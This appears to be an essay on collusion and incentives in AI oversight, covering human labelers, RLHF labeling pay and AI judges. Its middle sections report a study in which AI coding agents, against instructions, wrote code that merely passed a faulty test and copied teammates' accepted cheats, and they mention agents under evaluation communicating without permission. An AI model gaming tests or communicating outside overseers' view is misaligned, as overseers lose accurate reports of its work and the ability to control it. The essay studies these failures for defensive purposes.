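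If only two labelers in a group collude, they will agree with each other unusually often and with everyone else about as often as before. This pattern can be seen without knowing the right answers, although *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) argues that nobody can detect collusion without them. The paper's claim is true if the whole group colludes. The two labelers from the previous section agreed on 84% of comparisons instead of the 68% expected from unrelated mistakes. If each of them also agrees with other equally accurate labelers 84% of the time, the likely cause is a set of comparisons that everyone gets wrong. If each agrees with the others only 68% of the time, the two may be copying, or they may just have similar opinions. Giving them different partners and separate batches of work would help show which.

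Random assignment also makes collusion harder to arrange. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), a paper on designing payments for work that nobody can check directly, recommends giving workers random, partly overlapping sets of tasks, because people who all receive the same set can agree on a pattern of answers beforehand. But random assignment can't stop workers from coordinating on something visible in every task, such as answer length. To catch that, a company needs an outside standard, as Gujarat needed independent measurements.

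### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheating

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools, increasingly work in teams and build on one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads through such teams, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. (Each agent was one working session of a model.)

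The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code just to make the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled with whether the system had accepted it.

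Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These cheats came from live teammates, so some of that gap could reflect problems on which any agent was likely to cheat. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96% in the same model and from 17% to 58% in another.

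The starting rates varied partly because some agents' instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may depend on the setup, since Vaid cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

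To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous round's code from six neighbors. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round, and the record did not show whether the system had accepted any of the code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Differences between problems may also explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%.

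Calling this collusion would be an exaggeration. The agents shared an interest in getting their code accepted, and the record gave them a way to coordinate, but they made no deal and weren't supposed to check one another. They seem to have learned from the record both how to cheat and that cheating was acceptable. Their responses to warnings from honest agents support the second part. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had.

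One experiment included a checker, an AI reviewer that read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the workers who cheated. Giving one copy of the model the job of judging was enough to make it strict. This is encouraging for role separation with AI systems, although the experiment gave the reviewer no reason to be lenient. An obvious next test would be to show the reviewer a record of other reviewers approving similar cheats.

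However, the strict reviewer didn't stop cheating from spreading. Nearly all the cheats in the record were labeled as rejected, but 59 of 172 workers still cheated after seeing them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Keeping agents apart may also be harder than it sounds. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, and others have reported incidents in which agents under evaluation communicated without permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't yet clear how strongly the agents influenced one another.

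### What carries over to a model in training

Tirole's worker and supervisor could bargain, but a language model in RLHF can't offer its labeler a share of the reward, and the labeler has no reason to care whether the model's reward goes up. The labeler can still benefit from approving a bad answer, though, and training can reinforce such answers without either side proposing a deal.

Suppose a labeler earns $4 per comparison. Checking the answers properly takes 15 minutes, so she earns $16 an hour. If one answer looks so polished that she feels safe choosing it after five minutes, she earns $48 an hour. Training then favors polished answers, whether or not they are right. The labeler does less work and the model gets more reward, while the company pays for comparisons that weren't properly checked. A side deal between the labeler and the model would have the same result, but here the company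 can't detect the problem by looking for communication between them, because there is none.

Random assignment is less useful here than it was in Gujarat, where it stopped plant operators from seeking out auditors who would accept their readings. A model in training doesn't choose its labelers, but it produces many different answers, and training reinforces the kinds that labelers accept. Assigning labelers at random doesn't help when an answer would please any labeler in a hurry.

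Changing how labelers are paid should carry over better, at least where they know how to find the right answer but skip the work. Paying for time instead of volume would remove the gain from choosing quickly, and rechecking a random sample would make careless choices riskier. The people who recheck must reach their own verdicts before seeing the labelers' choices, as the engineering colleges did by taking their own measurements. Otherwise, a bonus for matching their verdicts would reward agreement even when both sides are wrong, and many of Weisel and Shalvi's pairs lied when they were paid for matching.

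With AI judges, a company has more control because it can set the rewards on both sides. It can give a critic whatever the solver loses, as Kenton and colleagues did, so that the two have no common interest in the reward itself. But the two systems may still share interests they had before this training, especially if both are copies of one model.

Gujarat's reform also relied on instruments that gave the same reading no matter who used them. Auditors knew, or could have found out, that a plant was over the limit, and better incentives led more of them to report it. Better incentives do much less about a labeler's sincere mistakes, especially if the people who recheck her work make the same ones.
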